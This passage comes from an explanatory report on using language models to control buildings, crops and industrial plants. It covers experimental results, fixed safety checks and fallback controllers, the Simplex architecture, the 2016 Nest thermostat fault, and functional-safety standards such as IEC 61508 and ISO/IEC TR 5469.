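| ThermoLLM | 5% | 20% | 6% | 21% | 9% | 10% |

In June the seasonal rule kept the buildings most comfortable but used the most energy. In January it did very badly on comfort. The Chicago office averaged −0.48 on the formula's scale, where −0.5 is the coldest acceptable value, so slightly higher winter setpoints would probably have removed many of the violations, though they would have required more heating. ThermoLLM ranked first in all six cases when energy and comfort counted equally, but this is weaker evidence than beating Guideline 36 would be.

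Bhatt and colleagues attribute much of ThermoLLM's success to its description of the building's layout. A program converts the building file into a graph that links each zone to its thermostat, its temperature sensor and the unit that supplies its air. Before each decision, code retrieves the links for every zone and adds them to the prompt, so the model can relate a warming room to the equipment that serves it. The graph uses Brick, a shared vocabulary for building equipment, so the same code could produce a graph for another building.

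The description may well help, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The researchers argue that the form of the description must matter, because DARLIN's prompt also described the layout and DARLIN did worse. But DARLIN differs in other ways, above all in its literature summaries. A fair test would run ThermoLLM with and without the graph, and the researchers don't report one.

The same problem affects the comparison of repeatability. In the five Arizona repeats, comfort followed the same pattern as energy use. ThermoLLM's comfort violations averaged 9.1% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, while DARLIN's averaged 11.8% and varied about six times as much. A fixed description of the building should improve repeatability because the model receives the same text every time, but removing the summaries alone would also improve it.

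Runs with similar total electricity use can also differ in how much each machine uses. GPT-5's three runs in the Tokyo office differed by only 0.6% in total electricity use, but the pump's use ranged from 23.3 to 36.4 kWh. An operator concerned about pump wear would need to look at each machine separately.

### How few systems reached a real building

Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and found only four that had reached the pilot stage, which they define as a short trial in a real building with measured results. None reported sustained use in routine operation. They rated three studies as close to practical use and the other 63 as research only.

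Office-in-the-Loop controlled a real office, choosing setpoints from sensor data, heat maps and occupants' feedback. Bhatt and colleagues cite results showing that it used 47.9% less energy than the baseline and reduced dissatisfaction with comfort by 26.3%. The energy saving was probably so large partly because the baseline was wasteful. By comparison, GPT-5 saved about 7% against well-designed rules.

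One person classified the studies in the review, which covers only peer-reviewed work and so leaves out preprints and any systems that companies have installed without publishing. The review's count shows how little tested evidence exists, but more systems could be in use than it suggests.

### A season of wheat

Farming is a slower process than air conditioning, and water and fertiliser can't be taken back once applied. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna manage a simulated wheat field for 241 days. Each day the model could do nothing, add 2 to 8 kg per hectare of nitrogen, phosphorus or potassium, or irrigate with 0.5 to 2 cm of water.

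Fixed code first sorted 15 readings, such as soil moisture and available nitrogen, into short reports. The model then worked in four roles:

- The Manager combined the reports into a summary.
- The Decision role chose an action and an amount.
- The Revision role could change the amount but not the kind of action.
- The Reflection role compared the outcome with what the others had expected and gave each of them feedback for the next day.

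A fixed safety guard checked that each revised action was valid and its amount permitted before it was executed. Four calls a day for 241 days came to 964 calls and 23.8 million tokens, or about 25,000 tokens per call. Delay hardly mattered because decisions were a day apart.

The researchers compared the system with an untreated crop, a fixed schedule and a reinforcement-learning controller. The reinforcement-learning controller was trained on one site in South Dakota with weather from 2000. The researchers then moved the test to a site in Belgium, with different soil and weather from 1984. Fertiliser amounts in the table are in kg per hectare.

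| Site | Controller | Yield (kg/ha) | Nitrogen | Phosphorus | Potassium | Irrigation (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | Reinforcement learning | 5,976 | 554 | 142 | 258 | 141 |
| South Dakota | GPT-5.6 Luna | 4,152 | 68 | 12 | 72 | 21 |
| Belgium | Reinforcement learning | 110 | 632 | 170 | 360 | 113 |
| Belgium | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6,519 | 98 | 16 | 100 | 28.5 |

On its home site, reinforcement learning produced 44% more grain but used nearly seven times as much water and eight times as much nitrogen. Even at the largest permitted doses, it must have irrigated or fertilised on at least 192 of the 241 days to reach those totals. Whether the extra grain justified the extra water and nitrogen would depend on prices, but few farmers could apply 1.4 metres of irrigation water in a season.

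The fixed schedule used 30 kg of nitrogen, 6 kg of phosphorus, 12 kg of potassium and 2 cm of water at both sites, far less than the language model used. Kaushik and colleagues plot yields for the schedule and the untreated crop, but discuss only how the language model compares with reinforcement learning. The schedule is a weak baseline because it follows the crop's growth stages regardless of soil conditions. A fairer fixed program would irrigate when soil moisture fell below a threshold and could use about as much water and fertiliser as the language model.

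### Why changed conditions favour a language model

The reinforcement-learning controller trained for about a million simulated days, or roughly 4,100 repetitions of the same season. Its inputs included the number of days since the start, so it could have learned to act by the calendar alone, which would fail in another climate. It also received its readings as scaled numbers, and values outside its training range could have led to poor actions. The researchers don't identify which problem caused the crop to fail.

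GPT-5.6 Luna had not trained on either site, so only the reinforcement-learning controller faced a change from familiar to unfamiliar conditions. The language model could use general knowledge about wheat at both sites and respond to the latest readings. For example, after a dose of potassium raised the amount available in the soil from 0.138 to 1.284, it added no more potassium and applied a little nitrogen instead. The language model's yield was 57% higher in Belgium than at the other site, but this doesn't measure how well it adapted, because the Belgian site may suit wheat better.

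Broader training can make reinforcement learning much less fragile. The Tokyo controller trained on a month of weather from the year before the test. On the cool, humid last day, it kept every zone within the temperature and CO₂ limits, while GPT-5 kept the temperatures in range but briefly exceeded the CO₂ limit. In the 2023 study, random errors in the outdoor temperature lowered the reinforcement-learning score from 1.21 to 1.07 and the score of one version of GPT-4 from 1.16 to 1.15.

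A language model is most attractive where conditions change and nobody has the data or time to train a controller for each site. Its advantage over a fixed rule is less certain, because a rule that responds to measurements can also work at a new site. A soil-moisture threshold would need different numbers for different soils, but it wouldn't depend on past weather data.

### What the simulators leave out

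The wheat simulator limits growth through water and three nutrients, so its results don't cover losses to pests, disease or hail. It also reports the soil's available nitrogen every day. A farmer would need frequent soil tests or sensors to know this, and measurement errors would enter every prompt. Kaushik and colleagues plan to test the system on real plants.

The office simulators also simplify real conditions. Shioda and colleagues didn't calibrate theirs against a real building, and it treats the air in each zone as perfectly mixed. In a real office, a sensor by the door may show 26 °C while someone at a sunny window is at 28 °C. ThermoLLM's comfort scores assume that walls and windows are as warm as the air, which is least likely to be true in very cold weather, such as on a January night in Chicago.

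Real equipment also ages and breaks. If a damper sticks half open, the prompt still lists the last commanded position as if the damper had reached it, unless a sensor measures the actual position. Delay would also be a problem in a working building, though a milder one than with the laboratory heaters. GPT-5 took an average of 45 seconds of each five-minute interval to choose its commands, and 94 seconds at worst.

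## Fixed checks and fallback controllers in a process plant

In a chemical plant, opening or closing the wrong valve can overheat a reactor. Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, therefore lets language models only propose actions, while fixed code checks each proposal and operates the equipment. The models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario. The code caught every invalid proposal in the categories it covered, so the protection it offers depends on which invalid proposals fall outside those categories.

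### Advice that fixed code must approve

Schall's system has four layers. The language model works in a monitoring layer that can observe the plant but can't operate it. Code gathers the plant's current state, recent measurements, piping and instrumentation diagram, and operating procedures into a text document for the model. The diagram is an engineering drawing of how vessels, pipes, valves and sensors connect, and every item on it is labelled with a tag. The model uses the document to generate a proposal, which one deterministic program verifies and another executes.

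The verifying program treats the diagram as a network and follows its connections. It makes four structural checks, illustrated here with invented proposals.

| Check | What the program looks up | Proposal it could reject |
|---|---|---|
| Tag existence | whether the item is on the diagram | open valve V-999, which the plant doesn't have |
| Actuatability | whether the plant can operate the item | set a temperature sensor to 80 °C |
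| Fail-state consistency | the position an item takes when it loses power | rely on a valve staying open in a power cut when its spring closes it |
| Downstream impact | what the item's pipes lead to | stop a pump that also cools a second reactor |

The program also has a list of forbidden actions for each scenario. The review *Large Language Models in Sensor-Driven Control Systems* recommends a similar division of work for factories, in which models interpret alarms, logs and procedures while established control code keeps running the machines.

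Schall tested the system on five synthetic scenarios. Three come from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 and that is now a common benchmark in control engineering. The other two, a reactor called PolyReactor and a dryer, gave the best and worst results. One had no hallucinations and the other had safety violations in 70% of runs, so good results in one plant are weak evidence of how the system will perform in another.

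The rates are also rough because the robustness study had only 50 runs. If Schall divided them equally among the five scenarios, 70% would mean seven runs out of ten, and the true rate could be between about 35% and 93%.

In a separate test, Schall wrote 43 proposals to try out the checks, and the program missed none of the errors in its categories. Looking up a tag always shows whether it exists, so testing more proposals of the same kind would add little. The result also does not show whether the program might reject good proposals, because a program that rejected everything would score 100%, as with the impossible smart-home requests.

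### Permitted but wrong

The fixed checks cover only structural errors and actions that someone has listed as forbidden. Suppose a reactor is overheating and its cooling valve should go from 40% to 90% open, but the model proposes 45%. The checks could pass this proposal because the valve exists, the plant can move it, and no rule forbids opening it slightly. They could also pass the right action if the model proposed it an hour too late. If the model misses the fault altogether, there is no proposal to check.

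Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, try to cover more of these cases. Two of them, Vyas and Mercangöz, also ran the heater experiments at Imperial College. Their framework evaluates proposals for a simulated reactor and a distillation column. Each proposal has to pass five gates:

1. The record of the proposal is complete and consistent with the plant's description.
2. The evidence is valid, so a reading from a suspect sensor doesn't count.
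3. The proposal reflects the hazard correctly.
4. The operating procedure and the model's authority permit the action.
5. A check of the physical consequences finds them acceptable over a fixed period.

A proposal that fails any gate is ineligible, however well it does on the others. The plant's profile sets the period in the last gate, so a model can't cause the gate to miss a delayed danger by proposing a shorter period.

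The authority check has three settings. The model can be limited to explaining and recommending checks, allowed to propose limited corrections for a person to approve, or allowed to propose actions within a predefined range. Its authority can shrink during a fault but can't grow, even if its output describes a broader action as necessary. In one test case, the correct response is to call in someone with more authority instead of adjusting the column.

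Misra and colleagues score the diagnosis separately from the action. A model may correctly identify a loss of cooling but recommend a step that breaks the procedure. Another may fail to identify the fault but sensibly recommend holding the plant steady and calling the operator. The second response is safer, although a test of diagnosis alone would rank it lower. They stress that a pass does not prove safety, because people wrote the profile and may have left something out.

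### The Simplex architecture

A list of forbidden actions requires someone to foresee each danger. Lui Sha proposed a more general test in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In his Simplex architecture, a complex controller may act only while a simple, verified controller could still return the plant to a safe state. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

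According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers and update software on safety-critical systems. The architecture has three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose programmers can verify a slow program, Bubble Sort, but not a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A verified program then checks in one pass that the output is in order. If it isn't, or if a timer runs out first, Bubble Sort sorts the items instead. The final list is therefore always correct, whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that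 this would hold even if a person did the sorting, and it would also hold for a language model.

A program can't check a heater command as easily as it can check a sorted list. Sha's solution is to test only what the command could do to the plant, not whether it is a good command. The monitor allows the command if the plant would stay within the simple controller's stability margin and rejects it if it might lead to instability.

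Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software developed for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

The two controllers don't have to do the same job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out for systems that include language models and other large pretrained models. The safe controller for a heater may simply turn it off.

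### Simplex for a heater

To apply Simplex, an engineer must first find the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the plant safe. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, whose examples include a water-tank pump, the monitor calculates which states the plant could reach before the next decision. If any of them might lie outside the recoverable region, the simple controller takes over immediately.

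Take an oven that must never exceed 170 °C, with a simple controller that turns the heater off. Let *T* be the current temperature, *r* the fastest possible heating rate, Δ*t* the time until the monitor can next intervene, and *S* the further rise from heat stored in the element after the power is off. The model may keep the heater on only if

$$
T + r\,\Delta t + S \le 170 .
$$

Suppose that *r* is 1.5 °C per minute and *S* is 2 °C. The model then has to give up control above 166.5 °C if the monitor acts once a minute, or above 160.5 °C if it acts every five minutes. With a reading every second, the limit is about 168 °C, even if the model takes a minute to answer. A slow model therefore doesn't need a larger safety margin, as long as fast code can interrupt it. If the sensor can be wrong by 1 °C, each limit should be 1 °C lower.

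Protecting a room from cold is harder. The simple controller can turn the heater to full power, but on an extremely cold night the room may still lose heat faster than the heater supplies it. The room is then outside the recoverable region whatever the model does, and only a larger heater or better insulation would help.

Simpler safeguards don't require a prediction. The settings below are invented for a heater whose power a model chooses once a minute.

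| Safeguard | Example setting | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value limit | 0 to 80% power | 100% power | 80% power in a room that is already too warm |
| Rate limit | a rise of at most 10 points a minute | a jump from 0 to 80% | the same rise over eight minutes |
| Minimum on and off times | five minutes each | switching every minute | five minutes of heat at the wrong time |
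| Timer | 20 seconds per answer | an answer based on an old reading | a prompt but wrong answer |
| Separate cut-out | power off at 35 °C | dangerous overheating | any waste of energy below 35 °C |

The safeguards can interfere with one another. If the rate limit also applied to reductions, the heater would need eight minutes to go from 80% to off, and a minimum on-time could keep a heater running in an overheated room. An emergency shut-off therefore has to bypass both limits.

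If the model's answer arrives after the timer has run out, the software should discard it. Otherwise, a command based on an old reading could replace the fallback controller's newer command. Vyas and Mercangöz, whose heater experiments had long delays, warn that running the model in the cloud also risks network failures. They list deterministic fallback policies among the requirements for industrial use.

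The cut-out should be a switch in the heater's power line with its own temperature sensor and no connection to the model. Sha requires the whole simple part of the system to be protected in this way, so that faults in the complex part can't corrupt it. A model that could edit the fallback's thresholds, or run unrestricted code on the same computer, would violate this requirement.

### A simulation gate on a distillation column

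Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, applied this kind of check to a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, and its operators want a certain purity at the top and another at the bottom. Every five minutes, the model set both purity targets for a simulated column, and an ordinary controller adjusted the flows to reach them.

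Before a new pair of targets took effect, a gate copied the column's state and simulated the next 30 minutes. It checked the result against nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators. If the simulation broke any limit, the gate used the last targets it had accepted instead.

One failure was a slow drift in the purity target. At one operating point, the flow into the column rose by 20% and disturbed its purity. Without the gate, the model treated the disturbed purity as the new target in six of ten runs, and moved the target further as the purity worsened. The gate still allowed the first few steps, because each was harmless for the next 30 minutes, and intervened only when the simulation crossed a limit.

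The gate prevented the worst outcomes, reducing the 95th-percentile accumulated purity error from 11.46 to 0.77. However, it couldn't bring the column back to its original targets, because the last accepted targets had drifted too. In a later test, adding one sentence to the prompt to clarify the goal prevented the drift in all ten runs.

A heater whose fallback repeated the last accepted command would have the same problem. If that command was 80% power, the heater would stay at 80% for as long as the model was unavailable. A hysteresis rule is a better fallback because it uses the current temperature and the original setpoint.

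The gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590, many of them for no good reason:

| Effect of the block | Proposals |
|---|---|
| The substitute changed the targets | 318 |
| The substitute was identical to the proposal | 221 |
| The run ended, because there were no accepted targets to substitute | 51 |

In 534 cases, the cause was a required purity exactly at the upper safety limit, which made even a tiny overshoot a violation. A thermostat set to 22 °C with a hard limit of 22 °C would have the same problem. At one operating point, the gate rejected the required purity itself, and all 50 runs ended at the first proposal. Because a check that is too strict can stop a plant that is working normally, Rosenthal's main remedy is to set the targets slightly inside the limits.

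A gate also can't make a poor controller perform well. When the column started far from its targets, the ungated model's 95th-percentile accumulated error was about a third of that under model predictive control. When the controllers only had to hold the column steady against disturbances, the model's error was about ten times that of model predictive control. When the model set the targets for PID controllers, the error was 1.8 to 8.2 times that of the same controllers with fixed targets. Rosenthal recommends model predictive control for routine regulation and a gated language model only where the plant needs new targets.

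These results come from one independent researcher and one simulated column. The gate also predicted the column's behaviour with the same equations used to simulate it. In a real plant, the predictions would be less accurate, and the gate would need wider margins.

### How many unsafe commands get through

A simple product gives the number of unsafe commands to expect. If a model makes *N* decisions a year, *p* is the chance that a proposal is unsafe and *m* is the share of unsafe proposals that the check misses, the expected number is

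$$
N \times p \times m .
$$

One decision a minute makes 525,600 a year. If 0.1% of the proposals are unsafe and the check misses 1% of those, about five unsafe commands a year reach the heater:

$$
525{,}600 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 5.3 .
$$

If a model is right 99.9% of the time and a check catches 99% of its errors, half a million decisions will produce about 500 errors, and the check will miss about five of them.

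Engineers can calculate the chance of a year without unsafe commands from the expected number, using the exponential reliability formula in *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois slides that draws on Sha's work. If unsafe commands occur independently and λ is the expected number per year, the chance of having none in *t* years is *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. The rates in the next table are invented, except for the one in the last row, which is the highest rate of unsafe proposals in Schall's study.

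| Decisions | Unsafe proposals | Share missed | Expected per year | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every minute | 0.1% | 1% | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| every 15 minutes | 0.1% | 1% | 0.35 | 70% |
| every minute | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 200 a year, as advice | 70% | 1% | 1.4 | 25% |

An adviser that is wrong most of the time can therefore still send fewer unsafe commands to the equipment than a much more accurate model that acts every minute. This is a good reason to use a model rarely, though operators would soon ignore an adviser that was wrong 70% of the time.

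An unsafe command leads to an accident only if the separate cut-out also fails. If the cut-out fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act, and its failures are independent of the model's, the oven would overheat dangerously about once in 190 years.

The share of unsafe proposals that the gate misses is the hardest number to estimate. It has to be measured on unsafe proposals that the model actually makes, because errors that an engineer invents for a test may be easier to catch. In Rosenthal's simulation, the gate caught every proposal that broke a limit within 30 minutes, but it let through the early steps of the drift every time. Errors can also come in groups, so an average of five unsafe commands a year could mean none for four years and then 25 in one evening.

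### Shared sensors and rapid handovers

The product also understates the risk when the same fault affects both the model and the check. Suppose a room's temperature sensor falls behind a curtain next to a cold window and reads 15 °C, while the room is at 24 °C. The model calls for heat, and the recovery check allows it because the reading is far below any limit. The hysteresis rule would also heat the room. Only a cut-out with its own sensor would eventually stop the heater.

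*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design errors. Different algorithms or different kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that engineers must examine shared power, processors, memory, communication and timing as well as shared sensors. For example, a fallback on the same small computer as a local language model may start late because the model is using the whole processor.

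Switching between controllers can cause problems even if both work well. Duke University's *Safety for Switched Systems* shows that badly timed switches between two stable modes can make a system unstable. With a heater, frequent switching is more likely to cause wear. If the monitor takes over at 166.5 °C and turns the heater off, the oven soon cools to 166.4 °C. The model then regains control, turns the heater on, and loses control again a moment later.

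Hysteresis solves this problem for controllers as it does for heaters. The fallback could take over at 166.5 °C and hand back control only below 160 °C, or after ten minutes without a rejected command. If the fallback is a PID controller, the software also has to reset the controller's sum of past errors at the handover. This sum can grow very large while another controller is in control, and would then cause a sudden jump in power.

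Some designs avoid handovers by adjusting each unsafe command just enough to make it safe. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that these safety filters can cause chattering, or rapid back-and-forth corrections. Simplex, by contrast, lets the complex controller act only where engineers can prove the system can recover, so a cautious proof makes the fallback take over unnecessarily.

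### The Nest thermostat fault of January 2016

Fixed programs also fail. In January 2016, a software bug drained the batteries of some Nest thermostats, which then stopped controlling the heating. Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* (2016) reported that Nick Bilton, a New York Times writer, woke up in the middle of the night to a cold home. Higginbotham (2016), in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, wrote that Bilton was one of the few people affected.

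The bug had arrived with an earlier software update but "didn't show up for about two weeks", according to Nest's co-founder Matt Rogers, quoted in The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (2016). The article dates the update, version 5.1.3, to December. Google's *Nest thermostat software update history* dates that version to 17 November 2015 and version 5.1.5 to 10 December. Nest may have released version 5.1.3 gradually, or the article may name the wrong version.

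Nest first told owners to restart their thermostats by hand. According to IBTimes UK's *Nest not working*, a later update solved the problem for 99.5% of those affected. Google's history also lists a 21 January update that further improved slow or unresponsive thermostats.

A deterministic program can run for weeks before its stored state triggers a bug, so a test of a few days would have missed this one. Another disadvantage of identical software is that one faulty update can quickly reach thousands of homes.

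The heater design would not have protected the pipes from this fault, because a fallback program on the thermostat would have lost power too, and a cut-out only turns heating off. A house needs a second, simple thermostat with its own power supply that turns the heating on at, say, 5 °C.

Faults in a thermostat's battery, network connection or software updates are not a reason to choose a language model over fixed code. The thermostat would still need all three, and the model would add its own errors.

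### Choosing among tested controllers

Engineers can limit the model to choosing among controllers they have already tested, instead of checking each command. In *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues tried this in a simulated house. Every five minutes, four controllers trained by reinforcement learning each proposed a power level for the heat pump. The model received these proposals, the indoor temperature, forecasts of electricity prices and setpoints, and the reward each proposal would earn in the next step. It then chose one controller or gave weights for averaging two of the proposals.

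The best combination's reward, a measure of comfort and cost, was 5.1% higher than that of the best of the four controllers alone. This modest gain may be partly due to chance. With Mistral-7B, one of the models, the daily reward averaged about 210 with a standard deviation of more than 20, and the researchers ran only five days for each setting in that part of the study. Code could also have picked the proposal with the highest reward for the next step, so the model helps only if it accounts for later steps.

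The model can't issue an extreme command of its own under this design, because every command comes from a tested controller or lies between the proposals of two. It can still choose the wrong controller, and a series of switches can cause problems that no controller would cause alone. Averaging two proposals may also produce a command that suits neither plan, such as heating at half power when one controller would heat now because electricity is cheap and the other would wait for the sun.

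When the model gave invalid output twice in a row, the software handed the step to PPO, one of the four learned controllers. This fallback keeps the heat pump running, but engineers can't verify a trained network as easily as a hysteresis rule. Demirel and colleagues' design also allows PID and rule-based controllers, which would make safer fallbacks.

### Rules verified before use

A model can also be used before the equipment starts. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025), a model translates a request in ordinary language into a formal specification, and other software builds the controller. The requests describe reach-avoid problems, in which a system has to reach a goal without entering a forbidden region. For the oven, such a request might be "heat to 150 °C and never go above 170 °C".

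The software divides the possible states into a finite number of cells, then searches for actions that lead to the goal and avoid every forbidden cell. If it finds a solution, the controller meets the specification by design, provided the mathematical model of the equipment is accurate. The language model is not used once the controller is running.

A proof can't reveal that the specification is wrong. If the model writes 107 °C instead of 170 °C as the limit, the software will report that the oven can't reach 150 °C. If it writes 710 °C, the software will build a controller that satisfies the wrong limit. Bayat and colleagues therefore added a second agent that compares the specification with the request. Their system solved 80% of the test problems, compared with 20% for language models used directly.

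An 80% success rate would be hopeless for a model that acted every minute, but it may be acceptable for one that writes a new rule once a month. If one specification in five is wrong and an operator who reviews them misses one error in ten, the same product gives

$$
12 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.24
$$

wrong rules a year, or about one every four years. Each could do more damage than a single bad command, because the controller would follow it until somebody noticed. The operator should therefore confirm the limits first, as with the thresholds of the oven's English rule. A limit of 710 °C is easy to spot on a screen, and the separate cut-out would still turn the heater off if the operator missed it.

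## Standards and official guidance for AI in control systems

Engineers and regulators dealt with unreliable controllers long before language models, mostly with a separate protective system such as the oven's cut-out. Newer documents extend this approach to AI. Most are advice or voluntary standards, which a company has to follow only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

### The 2025 guidance on operational technology

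CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives voluntary advice to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre, published it jointly in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. The document's definition includes building management systems, so the advice is also relevant to the heating of a large office.

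The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and that it can invent plausible but false information. By safety they mean preventing physical harm, so the advice would rule out a model that decides whether to shut down an overheating reactor, but not one that chooses between 21 and 22 °C for a meeting room.

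For ordinary control, CISA and its partners recommend limiting how far AI runs equipment without a person taking part in the decisions. They warn that when AI influences control directly, a problem can get worse before operators notice it. They say companies typically use predictive models close to the equipment and language models in business systems, on data copied out of the plant. GPT-5's direct control of the simulated Tokyo office went well beyond this typical use of language models.

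Human approval is practical only if decisions are infrequent. A heater controller that decides once a minute would need 1,440 approvals a day, and nobody would check them all properly, but an operator could reasonably review a new setpoint each morning. The agencies also warn that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails, so they recommend training operators to check its output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses.

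False alarms make this checking harder. The agencies advise operators to compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, and a model detects 99% of faults but raises a false alarm in 2% of the other checks. In 1,000 checks, it would raise about 20 false alarms and one correct one. Although the model seems accurate, about 95% of its alarms would be false, and operators might ignore the correct one.

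The advice on failures closely matches the use of a fallback controller. CISA and its partners recommend:

- a mechanism that returns every AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control;
- performance and safety thresholds at which this happens;
- instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI, as part of the plant's emergency procedures;
- contracts that let the operator turn AI features off;
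- tests on separate equipment before any trial in the working plant.

They also prefer systems that send data out of the plant without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. An AI that only gives advice can work this way, because a person can enter its recommendations by hand. A cloud model that sets heater power every minute needs a route into the plant for its commands, which an attacker could also use.

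The agencies tell operators to consider whether an established technology already meets their needs before choosing AI. Established technology is enough for the oven with two thresholds.

### Safety functions and integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there in response to a particular dangerous event. In the oven that must never exceed 170 °C, the cut-out performs a safety function, but the controller that holds the oven near 150 °C does not unless someone relies on it to prevent overheating.

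The standard assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how much the function has to reduce risk. Higher levels permit fewer dangerous failures. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the limit is the share of demands (events that require it to act) on which it may fail dangerously. For one that acts more often or runs continuously, the limit is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

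The industrial sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists these limits in a customer guide. The table adds how long a test would have to run without a dangerous failure to support each limit with 95% confidence.

| Level | Limit for rare demands | Demands to test | Limit for frequent or continuous use | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 failure in 10 | 29 | 1 failure in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
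| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 in 1 million hours | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years |

### Why a small test cannot support these rates

The test times come from the same exponential formula as the chance of a year without unsafe commands, with λ now the number of dangerous failures per hour. Setting the chance of none in *t* hours to 5% gives the highest rate that a perfect test leaves plausible:

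$$
\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t} .
$$

For SIL 1, λ must be below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, so the test has to last about 300,000 hours. If one such failure occurs during the test, the required time rises to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

At one step a minute, the simulated oven's 1,000-step run would cover less than 17 hours. Even with no errors, a run that short could only rule out rates above about 0.18 failures per hour, which is 18,000 times the SIL 1 limit.

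Most of the 1,000 steps were ordinary decisions to leave the heater as it was, so they do not count as 1,000 demands or show that the model passed the test for SIL 2. A test of a cut-out has to create the dangerous event each time, for example by driving the oven towards 170 °C with the normal controller disabled.

At SIL 1, a controller that makes 60 decisions an hour could make at most one dangerous error in six million decisions. GPT-5's result in the running-total test implied about one error in 10,000 steps, which would be about 600 times the limit if every error were dangerous. Many errors would be harmless, but someone would have to show which ones.

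Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, since a thousand identical heaters would accumulate 300,000 hours in 12.5 days. However, they would all run in the same season, and a fault that needs a cold winter or weeks of stored data might not appear, as with the Nest thermostats in 2016. The earlier hours would also no longer count in full after a change to the model or the prompt.

Passing a long test isn't enough for software. Hardware can fail at random as it wears, but a software fault is systematic, meaning the same conditions trigger it every time until someone corrects the design. IEC 61508 therefore also requires developers to use methods that prevent and detect such faults, with stricter recommendations at higher safety integrity levels.

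### AI in IEC 61508

The current edition of the software part, from 2010, predates modern language models. It lists artificial intelligence among its design techniques only as a way to correct faults. The standard makes no recommendation about this technique at SIL 1 and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2 to 4. Developers can still use it at those higher levels if they justify it to the assessor.

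The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged. The report examines how far IEC 61508, an older functional safety standard, can apply to AI. Its entry on fault correction is marked as under review for a future edition.

Some of the standard's other methods transfer easily, such as guaranteeing a maximum response time, which makes sense for any controller. Tracing each safety requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it is much harder. In a fixed program, an engineer can find the line that turns the heater off at 170 °C, but a language model has no such line because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together.

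This also makes corrections risky. TR 5469 explains that training data added to reduce one risk can affect how the model handles others. If engineers fine-tune a heater model to cope with a stuck fan, they also have to retest its behaviour on cold nights.

### What TR 5469 adds

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it provides information but doesn't set requirements. Its most useful contribution is a scheme that classifies AI by its effect on a safety function. The examples in the table use the same oven.

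| Usage level | Place of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | in the safety system, able to make its decisions automatically | a model decides when to cut the power |
| A2 | in the safety system, unable to make its decisions | a model looks for faults in the cut-out's sensor |
| B1 and B2 | used only while developing the safety system | a model helps to write the cut-out's code |
| C | outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | a model sets the heater power, and its errors make the cut-out act more often |
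| D | isolated, with no effect on the safety function | a model on another computer writes energy reports |

Levels B1 and B2 differ in whether the function developed with AI can make decisions automatically.

A second scale has three classes. For Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient, as with a simple formula that an engineer can check. Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. TR 5469 places deep-learning models, which include language models, more often in Class II or III.

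The two scales together determine what a developer can do. There is no recognised way to use Class III technology at levels A to C. Technology of any class is acceptable at level D, even a model that nobody can verify, because good isolation keeps the safety function from depending on it.

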